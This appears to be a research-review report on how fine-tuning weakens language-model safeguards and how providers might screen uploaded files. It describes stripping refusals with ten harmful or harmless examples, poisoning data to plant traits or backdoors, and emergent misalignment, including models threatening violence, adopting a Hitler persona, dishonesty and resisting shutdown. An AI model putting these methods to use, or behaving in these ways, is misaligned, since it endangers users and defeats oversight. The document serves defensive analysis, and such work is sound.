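Running a similar check on the same file may add little, because it may repeat the same mistakes. If a second check were as good as the one above and made its errors independently, both would flag about 32 harmful jobs and 10 harmless ones, so about 76 percent of the jobs flagged twice would be harmful. Evidence from outside the file is valuable because its errors are less likely to depend on the file's wording. For example, a strange template that confuses a classifier doesn't affect how long the customer has had an account.

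Account history is the easiest such evidence to get, since the provider already holds it. Suppose half of all harmful jobs come from accounts less than a week old, and only 5 percent of harmless ones do. A new account then has a likelihood ratio of 10. That is far too little to justify turning away newcomers. Combined with the scam-writing file, though, it would raise the odds of harmful intent from 1:2 to 5:1, if honest fraud-prevention teams are no more likely than other honest customers to have new accounts. OpenAI uses history similarly in ChatGPT. Newsroom America reports that an attempt to find child-abuse material now brings a warning and a 24-hour pause, while repeated violations can get the account closed or reported to the authorities.

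Other companies hold some of the relevant history about a customer. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share signals about child sexual exploitation. A provider with access to similar signals about fraud could learn that a customer with a clean record on its own service had a bad one elsewhere.

A provider can also ask what the model is for, but an unsupported answer is weak evidence because fraudsters can claim to work in fraud prevention. Of the 15 owners of scam-writing files, 5 are fraudsters. If all 10 honest teams and 4 of the fraudsters give the same respectable answer, the chance that someone who gives it is a fraudster falls only from 33 to 29 percent. Evidence that is hard to fake lowers the chance much further. If 9 of the 10 honest teams can get their bank to confirm the project from the bank's official address, and a fraudster has a 1-in-20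 chance of doing the same, the chance that a confirmed customer is a fraudster falls to about 3 percent.

OpenAI sets a condition of this kind for access to its child-abuse classifier. According to ROOST, an organisation must apply and have a way to review flagged material and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that receives such reports. An applicant without a review process would find it harder to fake one than to write a sentence about good intentions.

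The customer's stated purpose may also differ from the purposes of the people who use the model. For example, a customer can truthfully describe a letter-writing app and still have fraudsters among the app's users. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* makes developers responsible for ensuring that their users comply with the law.

A customer's other uploads can help show a purpose that ten rows don't reveal. If the customer with the scam-writing file has also uploaded a scam-labelling file, the two look like parts of a project to build a scam detector. If the same customer has instead uploaded a file of replies that coax worried people into paying, fraud becomes much more likely. A provider that reviews each job separately would miss both clues. Repeated small uploads are not suspicious in themselves, though, because some honest customers split up rejected files to find the rows that caused the rejection.

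This evidence about the customer can mislead a provider if someone else has tampered with the customer's data. A bank with a clean ten-year record may upload a file that a contractor has altered. The record makes it very unlikely that the bank intends harm, but training on the file could still produce a harmful model.

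## How few examples does it take to weaken a language model's safeguards?

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to weaken a model's safeguards, in experiments that most later work builds on. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's live service, and they also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an openly published model from Meta. Before and after training, they sent each model the same 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibited, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

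The first datasets paired harmful requests with answers that complied. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo for five passes over ten such examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, and they spanned 11 subjects, too many for ten examples to include one on each. The model had therefore stopped refusing on subjects that the examples did not cover.

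A careful reader would have rejected this file. GPT-4 gave the top harm score to all 100 examples in the largest version of the dataset. OpenAI's screening at the time accepted them, and its public moderation tool flagged only 21 of the 100 answers. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing, so the screening may have improved since.

The second experiment used ten examples with no explicitly harmful content, which neither the moderation tools nor GPT-4 flagged. These examples weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo almost as much as those in the first experiment. In the third, the researchers trained on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, to imitate customers who mean no harm.

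| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 explicitly harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 explicitly harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples without explicit harm, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (harmless), 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless), 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

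The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own standing instructions to the model. Harmless data weakened the safeguards less, but after one pass through Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave answers rated most harmful to almost a third of the harmful requests. After harmless training, the safeguards were consistently among the weakest for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. None of these is among the four kinds of harm that Microsoft tests for on Azure.

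Alpaca and Dolly each contain many thousands of examples, so the third experiment didn't show that a small harmless file can be dangerous. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When Safety Routing Breaks* by training all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, a newer Meta model, on 100 Alpaca examples. The share of unsafe answers to the same 330 requests rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent.

### Why so little data is enough

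A few examples can weaken safeguards partly because the model trains on them repeatedly. After fine-tuning on the ten examples that contained no explicit harm, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 7.3 percent with three passes through the data, 49.1 percent with five and 87.3 percent with ten.

Repetition can't fully explain why so few examples are enough. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on ten harmful examples, each of the five passes used all ten at once to make a single change to the weights. Five changes are surely too few to teach a model about malware, fraud and nine other subjects. This supports Stanford HAI's suggestion that such training uncovers behaviour the model already had. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that a version of Llama 2 from before its safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6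 percent of the test requests. Safety training cut that to zero by teaching the model to refuse, without removing what it knew.

The same researchers found that refusing depends mostly on how an answer begins. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a particular harmful answer is therefore

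P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer | first token)

Suppose the first factor is 50 percent and the second is 90 percent before safety training, and that safety training cuts the first to 0.01 percent but leaves the second unchanged. The model would almost never give the harmful answer, but later training that restored the first factor would bring back the whole answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, where "alignment" means training a model to behave as its developers intend.

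The researchers had good evidence that real models are close to this extreme. The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96.1 percent of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the version without safety training start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent without any further training. They also compared the two versions' predictions token by token and found that most of the difference was in the first few tokens.

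They suggest that this comes from the way developers do safety training. People who write example answers for it refuse dangerous requests from the first word. Nobody naturally writes an answer that gives half of a dangerous recipe and then refuses to finish, so the model gets little practice at stopping midway.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples most strongly affects the first few tokens of an answer, because improbable tokens add most to the loss, the sum that training reduces. If a model that normally refuses gives the first token of a compliant answer a probability of 0.01 percent, that token adds 9.2 to the loss, while a later token with a probability of 50 percent adds 0.7. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured this pattern while training Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples. The first tokens had the largest errors and received the strongest corrections. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.5 to 22.4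 percent after two weight updates, and to 87.9 percent after six.

### How well the explanation holds up

If refusals depend on the first few tokens, protecting those tokens during fine-tuning should preserve the refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this by changing the training formula so that it strongly restricted changes to the first five tokens and only weakly restricted changes to later ones. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 had a harmfulness rate of 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent under the standard formula. With a harmless dataset of chat summaries, the change reduced the rate from 23.4 to 3.2 percent and barely affected summary quality.

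A second test gave a weaker result. The researchers trained Llama 2 on 256 examples in which an answer starts to comply with a harmful request and then breaks off to refuse, so that its refusals no longer depended only on how an answer began. Fine-tuning on harmless datasets then weakened the model's safeguards less. Harmful datasets still weakened them, although in several cases by less than before. This makes sense, because training on complete harmful answers can weaken later refusals as well as early ones.

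Shallowness does not explain why some models keep their safeguards much better than others. Google's Gemma began 96.7 percent of its answers to the harmful requests with "I am unable", so its refusals look about as shallow as Llama 2's. But the chat summaries that raised Llama 2's rate from 1.5 to 23.4 percent raised Gemma's only from 1.8 to 2.0 percent.

The choice of harmless data also matters, and its effect varies by model. According to *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B still refused 97.8 percent of harmful requests after training on school maths problems, but only 49.6 percent after the same training on Alpaca. The maths problems did weaken another small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, whose refusal rate fell from 95.5 percent to 81.0 percent.

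Researchers have proposed several other causes. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists some, including the possibilities that safety depends on a small fraction of the weights and that the damage depends on how closely the new data resembles the safety training data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety as forgetting, much as the image generator trained on one dog forgot what other dogs look like.

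Forgetting seems the least likely of these, at least for small datasets, because the refusals come back so easily. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples were enough to reduce harmful answers to zero after training on 100 harmless ones. They argue that the model still recognises a harmful request but that fine-tuning disrupts the last step, in which this recognition leads to a refusal. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and even in the weakened model, a signal in favour of refusing grew from layer to layer, but a signal in favour of complying grew faster and ended up stronger. Copying the final layer's state from the original model into the weakened one restored 96.9 percent of the lost preference for refusing.

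In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained each of six models on 100 harmful examples. The models then refused almost nothing, but a simple classifier could still largely separate harmful from harmless requests by reading the models' internal states. The classifier worked almost as well on models with no safety training, so this result is only limited evidence that the safety training survived. The ability to tell the requests apart seems to come from the original training, and would remain whatever happened to the safety training.

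These findings are compatible with shallow alignment if a model can recognise harm throughout an answer but mostly acts on it at the start. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports the first part, reporting that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow clearer the further it gets into a harmful answer. However, the opening words only partly determine what follows. When Guo and colleagues made a weakened Llama 3.1 begin its answers with a refusal, 35 percent were still harmful, down from 86 percent. In a version that had received much more safety training before it was weakened, the same opening cut harmful answers from 60 to 2 percent. Much of the damage therefore happens in the first few tokens, but nobody can yet use this to predict which model will resist which file.

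### Are newer models harder to weaken?

Safeguards mostly do not survive fine-tuning on harmful data. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 openly published models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 family and five models that researchers had specially hardened. It applied nine tampering methods to each model, mostly forms of fine-tuning, and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. Every model reached at least 0.74 under at least one method while keeping at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. These are worst-case results, because the researchers searched through 40 training configurations for each combination of model and method, which an ordinary customer would not do.

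A larger model was no safer either. In a smaller set of tests with 64 harmful examples, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version. *RefusalGuard* (2026) used as few as ten harmful examples and trained only adapters. Qwen2.5-7B then gave harmful answers to between 72 and 79 percent of the requests in three tests. Lee and colleagues tried between 5 and 100 examples. The number needed to remove refusals varied by model, but 100 was enough for all six.

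The best evidence on closed models comes from the 2025 audit study by Egler and colleagues, who used OpenAI's live service to fine-tune versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They confirmed that all eight of their deliberately harmful jobs produced models that would give harmful answers. The 2026 studies above tested only openly published models, so they don't show whether a newer commercial model such as Gemini 3.5 Flash would resist better. There is no obvious sign that developers have solved the underlying problem, and *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

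The results for harmless data are more encouraging, mainly because of adapters. When Guo and colleagues trained an adapter on the 100 Alpaca examples instead of changing all the weights, Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to only 2.4 percent of the requests, fewer than before training. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 4.5 percent. The researchers suggest that an adapter limits how much a small dataset can change the model. An adapter protects less as the dataset grows. With 5,000 harmless examples, the rate for Llama 3.1 was 44.8 percent even with an adapter, although the rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose only to 9.1 percent.

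*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also accidentally weaken the safeguards of language models that take sound as input, not just text-only models.

### What a weakened model reveals about the customer

A provider can infer little about a customer's intent from how much fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards. In the 2023 experiments, a model fine-tuned for three passes on ten examples chosen to weaken its safeguards had a harmfulness rate of 7.3 percent, while a model fine-tuned for one pass on the benign Alpaca dataset had a rate of 31.8 percent. A provider that judged customers by these rates would have been more suspicious of a customer who used Alpaca with no harmful intent.

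An honest customer may not notice the weakened safeguards. After Qwen2.5-3B was trained on the maths problems, its accuracy in maths rose from 58.2 to 68.4 percent, and the share of harmless requests it mistakenly refused fell from 19.8 to 7.3 percent. Someone building a maths tutor would see only improvements unless they tested the model with dangerous requests.

The low base rate of malicious customers makes the problem worse. Suppose again that 100 of 100,000 fine-tuning jobs come from customers who mean harm, that 80 of those jobs weaken the model's safeguards, and that 10 percent of the other jobs do too. The provider would then have 80 weakened models from malicious customers and 9,990 from everyone else, so fewer than one in 100 would belong to someone who meant harm.

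Weakened safeguards should be better evidence of harmful intent when the file is small and the provider trains only adapters. For Qwen2.5-7B, 100 harmless examples left the rate of unsafe answers at 4.5 percent in one study, while ten harmful ones pushed it above 70 percent in another. The tests differed, but the gap is large. If only 1 percent of harmless jobs weakened the model by accident, the provider in the example would have 999 innocent weakened models instead of 9,990. About 7 percent of all weakened models would come from malicious customers, still far too few to justify treating every owner as a suspect.

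The provider has good reason to withhold or repair a weakened model whoever owns it, since its users could get dangerous answers. But if a check is meant to identify malicious customers, flagging many of these models counts as a false alarm. Some of the false alarms in the audit study by Egler and colleagues were high risk scores for harmless jobs that had weakened the model's safeguards.

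## Can examples that look harmless teach harmful behaviour?

When ten examples remove a model's refusals, they mostly uncover behaviour that the model already had. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour outside the subject of the training data. For example, a model trained only to write code may start to recommend violence in a conversation about friendship. If the files that cause such changes look harmless, a provider could read every row and still not foresee them.

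### Insecure code and bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including statements about harming people or taking over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

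*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of the rows. The code is supposed to check that a web address belongs to the user's company, mycompany.com. But a full stop in its search pattern matches any character, so the check would also accept a-mycompany.com, which a stranger could register. A programmer who knows about security would spot the mistake, but a moderation classifier that looks for hate or violence probably would not.

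In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on this version did not make the model broadly misaligned. A check that scored only the answers would rate the two datasets equally, although one is much more dangerous to train on. The result also supports Egler and colleagues' decision to class insecure code for educational purposes as harmless when they tested their auditor.

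The misbehaviour is rarer than the most quoted figure suggests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6 percent on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 openly published models, using 5,400 rows. They also trained a copy of each model on secure code to separate the effect of the flaws from that of fine-tuning in general. They had both copies of each model complete 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person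 down with a gun.

GPT-4o again became misaligned, by 13.4 percentage points on the sentence completions and 23.1 points on a test of deception. But only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect in both training runs. Three others showed it in only one, so a model trained on the same file can pass or fail a test depending on chance.

Bad advice produces misalignment more reliably than bad code does. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them scored worse on the sentence completions. This is partly unsurprising, since both the advice and some of the sentences concern people's safety. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, found broad misalignment after training on incorrect advice in several fields, and none after training on correct advice.

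A bad answer can look mild. In one row of the medical data, someone asks whether a new exercise routine and a dietary supplement affect whether they can give blood, and the answer tells them to wait at least six months. The advice is wrong, but it contains nothing that a provider prohibits, and a reader without medical knowledge might mistake it for caution.

Some datasets that cause misalignment contain no wrong answers. Li and colleagues also used a dataset in which the model expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Models trained on it gave misaligned answers to some of the same eight questions. No usage policy forbids such tastes, though a reviewer might wonder why a customer wanted a model that had them.

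### Old bird names

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on roughly 200 rows in which it identified birds by names no longer in use. In conversations unrelated to birds, the model then behaved as if it lived in the nineteenth century. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

A museum might upload exactly this file to label an old collection. A model with outdated beliefs about telegraphs does little damage, but the same process can produce a more harmful persona. In another of the team's experiments, fine-tuning on 90 rows, none of them harmful by itself, led a model to adopt the persona of Hitler and become broadly misaligned.

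A dataset's side effects often carry over from one model to another. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes 6,575 datasets, 72 percent of which had their side effect in all five of the other models tested. The most surprising effects carried over less often.

### Number sequences

Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a trait can pass between models through data that shows no visible sign of it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any answer that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Numbers from a misaligned model passed on misalignment in the same way.

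The transfer worked only when both models had the same base model or very similar ones. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why. If two models start from the same weights and one is changed slightly, a small enough training step that makes the second model imitate the changed one will also move the second model's weights toward the changed model's, or at least not away from them. This holds whatever the outputs are about.

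Subliminal learning could affect a careless customer, because many people use one model to write training data for another. If a shop's first tuned model has picked up a fault, and the shop uses it to write the examples for a second, the second model may pick up the fault too, even if every example looks fine.

Later work found effects that are not limited to one family of models. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) used preference data, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. They chose a subset of a large public collection that contained no Spanish, and models trained on that subset responded in Spanish. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which 25,000 pairs chosen from 740,000 made several models sycophantic (too eager to agree with the user) or misaligned.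 Aden-Ali and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker in ordinary files of prompts and responses, because the rows tend to be more alike.

Filtering does not reliably solve the problem. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a planted behaviour survived all 11 data-level defences they tested. They recommend also examining the model's internals and auditing it after training.

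### A side effect that Anthropic did not intend

These side effects all appeared in research experiments, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes one in a commercial product. Anthropic had given an earlier model, Opus 4.7, training focused on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents, which are other AI systems that try to exploit it. The company found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and removed it for Opus 4.8.

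The case shows that a developer with good intentions can get a result it did not want, even when it chose the training itself and could inspect all of it. It is not evidence about ten-row files, because the card refers to training environments rather than a dataset and gives no size. The word "contributed" also allows for other causes.

Removing the training lowered profits in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. The gap was smaller at the next setting down, $7,971 against $5,787. Anthropic attributes the lower profits to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. A customer who fine-tunes a model to haggle with suppliers could also make it dishonest, and would probably notice the higher profits first.

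### Does fine-tuning select a character?

Researchers disagree about why narrow data has such wide effects, and the answer affects whether providers can screen a file by reading it row by row. One explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of writer from their original training text, and fine-tuning then selects whichever character, or persona, best fits the new rows. An undisclosed security flaw fits a saboteur better than a helpful assistant. But a flaw that the user requested for a class also fits a helpful assistant, which would explain why the educational version did no harm.

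The OpenAI study supports this account. It found patterns of activity inside the models that correspond to misaligned personas, and strengthening or weakening these patterns changed how much a model misbehaved. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) instead trained models on answers in the voice of a particular character. The character's traits then appeared in fields the training had not covered, such as car maintenance. Sycophancy and confidently making things up carried over strongly, while evil carried over more weakly.

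If fine-tuning works roughly like this, Bayes' rule shows how harmless rows could add up. Suppose an old bird name is 1.5 times as likely to come from a nineteenth-century writer as from a modern one. One such row is weak evidence, but ten independent rows multiply the odds of a nineteenth-century writer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Training does not literally perform this calculation, but the example suggests that a small file could be enough if all its rows point to the same character.

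A provider that scores rows separately would miss this pattern, because it would dismiss each of the ten rows as a weak signal. Reading the rows together could still reveal it. A reviewer can consider what sort of person would give all of these answers, or put that question to a language model, and either check is quick with only ten rows.

### Or does it just learn what is in the data?

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment can be explained without personas, as ordinary learning that is strongest on prompts resembling the training data. They took 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots and used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each prompt was from the training data. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how evil its answers were. Answers tended to be more evil when the prompt was closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations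 of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evil always fell as distance grew. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

They also changed the format of datasets but kept the content. In one case they turned bad medical advice into computer functions that returned the same advice. Changing the format alone cut misalignment by 52.5 percent on average, which is hard to explain if the model responds only to the kind of person who would give such advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds that misalignment usually rises steadily as the model fits its training data better, as one would expect from ordinary learning.

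Their case against personas is weaker than their case for distance. When they instructed models to be evil, without training them, they found no consistent link between distance and evil, and concluded that fine-tuning does something different. But that result is an average over four models that differed widely. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning. A persona might also come out more strongly in conversations that resemble its training data. The −0.73 correlation is between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance must predict any single answer less reliably.

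If this explanation is right, reading a dataset row by row is useful as long as the reader checks whether each answer is correct, as well as whether it is offensive. That takes a doctor for the blood-donation row and a security expert for the web-address row, or a language model with the knowledge of both. The provider should also expect the worst behaviour on prompts like the customer's own. Checking for correctness doesn't help with the recorder solos, because they are a matter of taste and have no wrong answer.

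### Or do many tiny effects add up?

Aden-Ali and colleagues offer a third explanation, which suits the number sequences best. They start from a regularity in how language models assign probabilities:

log P(response | instruction, prompt) ≈ ψ(prompt, response) · φ(instruction)

Here ψ and φ are lists of perhaps 10,000 numbers each, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. One list represents a trait, given by an instruction such as "answer in Spanish", and the other represents a training row. A row about baking bread has nothing to do with Spanish, but its product with the trait's list will still be very slightly positive (towards the trait) or negative (away from it). In most files these products roughly cancel out. If a file happens to contain more rows of one sign than the other, their sum can be large enough to change the model.

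A hypothetical example shows why the size of the file matters. Suppose that rows lean towards a trait by 0.02 on average, with random variation of about 1 from row to row. Over 10,000 rows, the total lean is 200 and the random variation is about 100, so the trait stands out. Over ten rows, the total lean is 0.2 and the variation is about 3, so the variation hides the trait. Repeating the ten rows doesn't help, because it multiplies both figures equally.

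If this is right, no reader can find the problem by checking individual rows, because no row has anything wrong with it. The provider would have to analyse the whole dataset statistically or test the trained model. But a ten-row file would be fairly safe from this danger, because each row would have to lean strongly towards the trait to have the same effect, and such rows should be easier to notice.

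The three explanations can all be partly true. Small correlations are the natural explanation for number lists, which contain no obvious character to imitate and no errors to copy. A persona explains the results from old bird names well. Ordinary learning explains much of the result for bad medical advice, and it also predicts which prompts will produce bad responses.

### How small can the file be?

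Most of the striking results come from files far larger than ten rows.

| Training data | Rows | What a careful reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 5,400 to 6,000 | Security flaws |
| Old bird names | About 200 | Outdated words |
| Harmless rows that produced a Hitler persona | 90 | Perhaps a pattern across the rows |
| Number lists | 10,000 | Nothing |
| Chosen preference pairs | 25,000 | Nothing obvious |

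Only the 90-row file is in the tens of rows. Betley and colleagues also trained on 500 distinct rows of insecure code, repeating them more often to make up for the smaller number, and the effect was weaker.

In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, models trained on 128 rows per step, and the researchers tested saved versions along the way. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the last version without a significant effect came at the eighth step or later, after the model had seen at least 1,024 rows. By then, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 percent of what it would learn about writing insecure code, so the narrow skill came before the misalignment. This does not directly test small files, because ten rows repeated 100 times also make 1,000.

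Misalignment also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3 percent of the default, misalignment fell by 76.5 percent and the model kept 97.7 percent of its performance on the task.

The effects can also depend on details that seem irrelevant. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples appeared to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of the effect came from a difference in response length. With lengths matched, the researchers could repeatedly push models into and out of misalignment. This is a reason for caution about the OpenAI study's finding that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed misalignment from insecure code.

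A single misalignment score does not describe a model well. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour. Models with the same score on the original eight questions showed different combinations of misbehaviour.

Real customers' files may be less dangerous than these experiments suggest. Most of the harmful datasets were synthetic and consistently bad. When the OpenAI researchers mixed correct and incorrect answers, the result depended on the share of incorrect answers. With data that people had written naturally, they found broad misalignment only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

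Researchers have clearly shown that fine-tuning on ten rows can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. None of the experiments in the table shows that ten innocent-looking rows can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects. There is a hint that so few examples could be enough if they were blatant. Li and colleagues put eight answers that any reader would recognise as evil into a model's prompt, without any training. The model's answers to other questions then averaged 17 out of 100 for evil, compared with 28 after fine-tuning on insecure code.

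## Can anyone predict the effect from the data alone?

Until 2026, it was hard to measure how well a careful reader can predict side effects, because researchers had only a few dozen known examples to test readers on. That year, in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Yaowen Ye and colleagues at the research group Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, used an automated search to find 6,575 more datasets of about 150 rows each. Fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on any one of them made it show one of eight chosen behaviours more often.

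Four of the behaviours are dangerous: encouraging self-harm, treating drinking and driving as normal, threatening the user, and resisting being shut down. The others are answering as if from the nineteenth century, losing composure when a user is hostile, recommending academic careers, and siding with an advanced alien civilisation against humanity. The rows in a dataset can look unrelated to its effect. For example, one dataset that made the model more likely to encourage self-harm includes advice on thickening a beef stew and fixing a printer.

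To score how natural each dataset looks, the researchers had a language model compare pairs of datasets and pick the one that looked more like real training data. They combined 16 comparisons per dataset into a rating, much as chess ratings combine the results of games. Single comparisons were unreliable, since swapping the order of the two datasets changed the model's preference in 41.7 percent of the pairs where it had a clear one. The combined ratings were much steadier, and many datasets scored as high as rows from a real public training collection.

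A second score measures how surprising each dataset's effect is. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 read each dataset in full and predicted which of the eight listed behaviours it would cause. The score is the share of the three that were wrong. For 20 percent of the datasets, all three were wrong.

Most of the effects are small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model trained on the stew and printer dataset scored 0.044 for encouraging self-harm, and only 5 of its 80 test answers showed any sign of it. Some effects also depend on chance. When the researchers trained new models on 540 datasets from an updated version of the collection, only 66 percent of the datasets passed the updated selection test again. So even someone who understood the data perfectly would get some predictions wrong.

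### Experts against a language model

Ye and colleagues tested 25 machine-learning researchers on 64 of the datasets and excluded four who failed an attention check. The remaining 21 made 168 predictions. For each prediction, they saw ten rows, could open the other 140 or so, and chose one of the eight behaviours. They were right in 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, was right in 86 percent of its trials on the same datasets.

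Random guessing does so well with eight options because most of the datasets changed several behaviours. After the experiment, the researchers trained two new models on each dataset and tested them for all eight behaviours. They counted as correct any behaviour that increased in both models, as well as the search's target behaviour. On average, about four of the eight options were correct.

A stricter scoring rule counts only the behaviour that the search targeted. The last column of this table shows the score someone would have got by answering "resisting shutdown" every time without reading anything.

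| What counts as correct | Random guess | 21 researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Always "resisting shutdown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour that increased | 50% | 63% | 86% | At least 67% |
| Only the behaviour searched for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% | 12.5% |

The more generous rule overstates how well GPT-5.6 Sol predicts the effect. In 82 of its 192 trials, it missed the behaviour the search had targeted, and in 64 of those it answered "resisting shutdown". The researchers accepted 44 of these answers, because 43 of the 64 datasets had increased that behaviour. They also accepted 12 of its 18 other misses. Ye and colleagues suspect that so many datasets increased resistance to shutdown because the original small model often gave stock disclaimers when asked about being shut down, and fine-tuning made it more willing to engage with the question.

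Always answering "resisting shutdown" would have scored higher than the human experts under the generous rule, so their 63 percent is even less impressive than it looks. That strategy does no better than guessing under the strict rule, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 57 percent is the better evidence that a language model can infer something about side effects from reading the rows.

The experts probably did slightly better than chance. Their margin was about 8 percentage points under the strict rule and 13 under the generous one, each with a 95 percent interval about 14 points wide. They had some idea of when they were guessing, since their accuracy rose with stated confidence.

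A provider has a harder task than the people and models in this test, who knew that every dataset had an effect and that it was on a list of eight. For most real files, the right answer may be "none of the above", but the researchers did not let the three GPT-5.6 models give that answer because models had chosen it too often in an early experiment.

Another of the researchers' tests is closer to what a provider would face. Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset without a list and named up to four behaviours that training might cause. Its best guess fully matched the behaviour the researchers had searched for in 19 percent of datasets, partly matched it in 37 percent, and matched it weakly or not at all in 44 percent. Some of the wrong guesses may have described other real effects. But every dataset in the collection had an effect, so the test can't show how often Claude would wrongly flag a harmless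 file.

### Do different models react the same way?

Trying to predict an effect from the data alone makes sense only if the data largely determines the effect. If fine-tuning on the same file made one model threatening and another old-fashioned, and left a third unchanged, nobody could predict the result without also studying the model.

The evidence is fairly encouraging. Ye and colleagues tried the datasets on five other Llama and Qwen models, one about eight times the size of the original, and 72 percent of the datasets had their effect in all five. The rate was 85 percent for the nineteenth-century persona and 55 percent for drunk driving. In experiments with 17 models and different data, Chen, Lee and colleagues (*Alignment Forecasting*, 2026) also found that the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model or behaviour.

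The effects that are hardest to predict also vary the most between models. Of the datasets whose behaviour the GPT-5.6 readers identified, 84 percent affected all five models, compared with 53 percent of those that all three readers got wrong. Some surprising effects therefore seem to depend on the particular model, as the hidden traits in number sequences did. For these, a provider would need to examine the model as well as the data.

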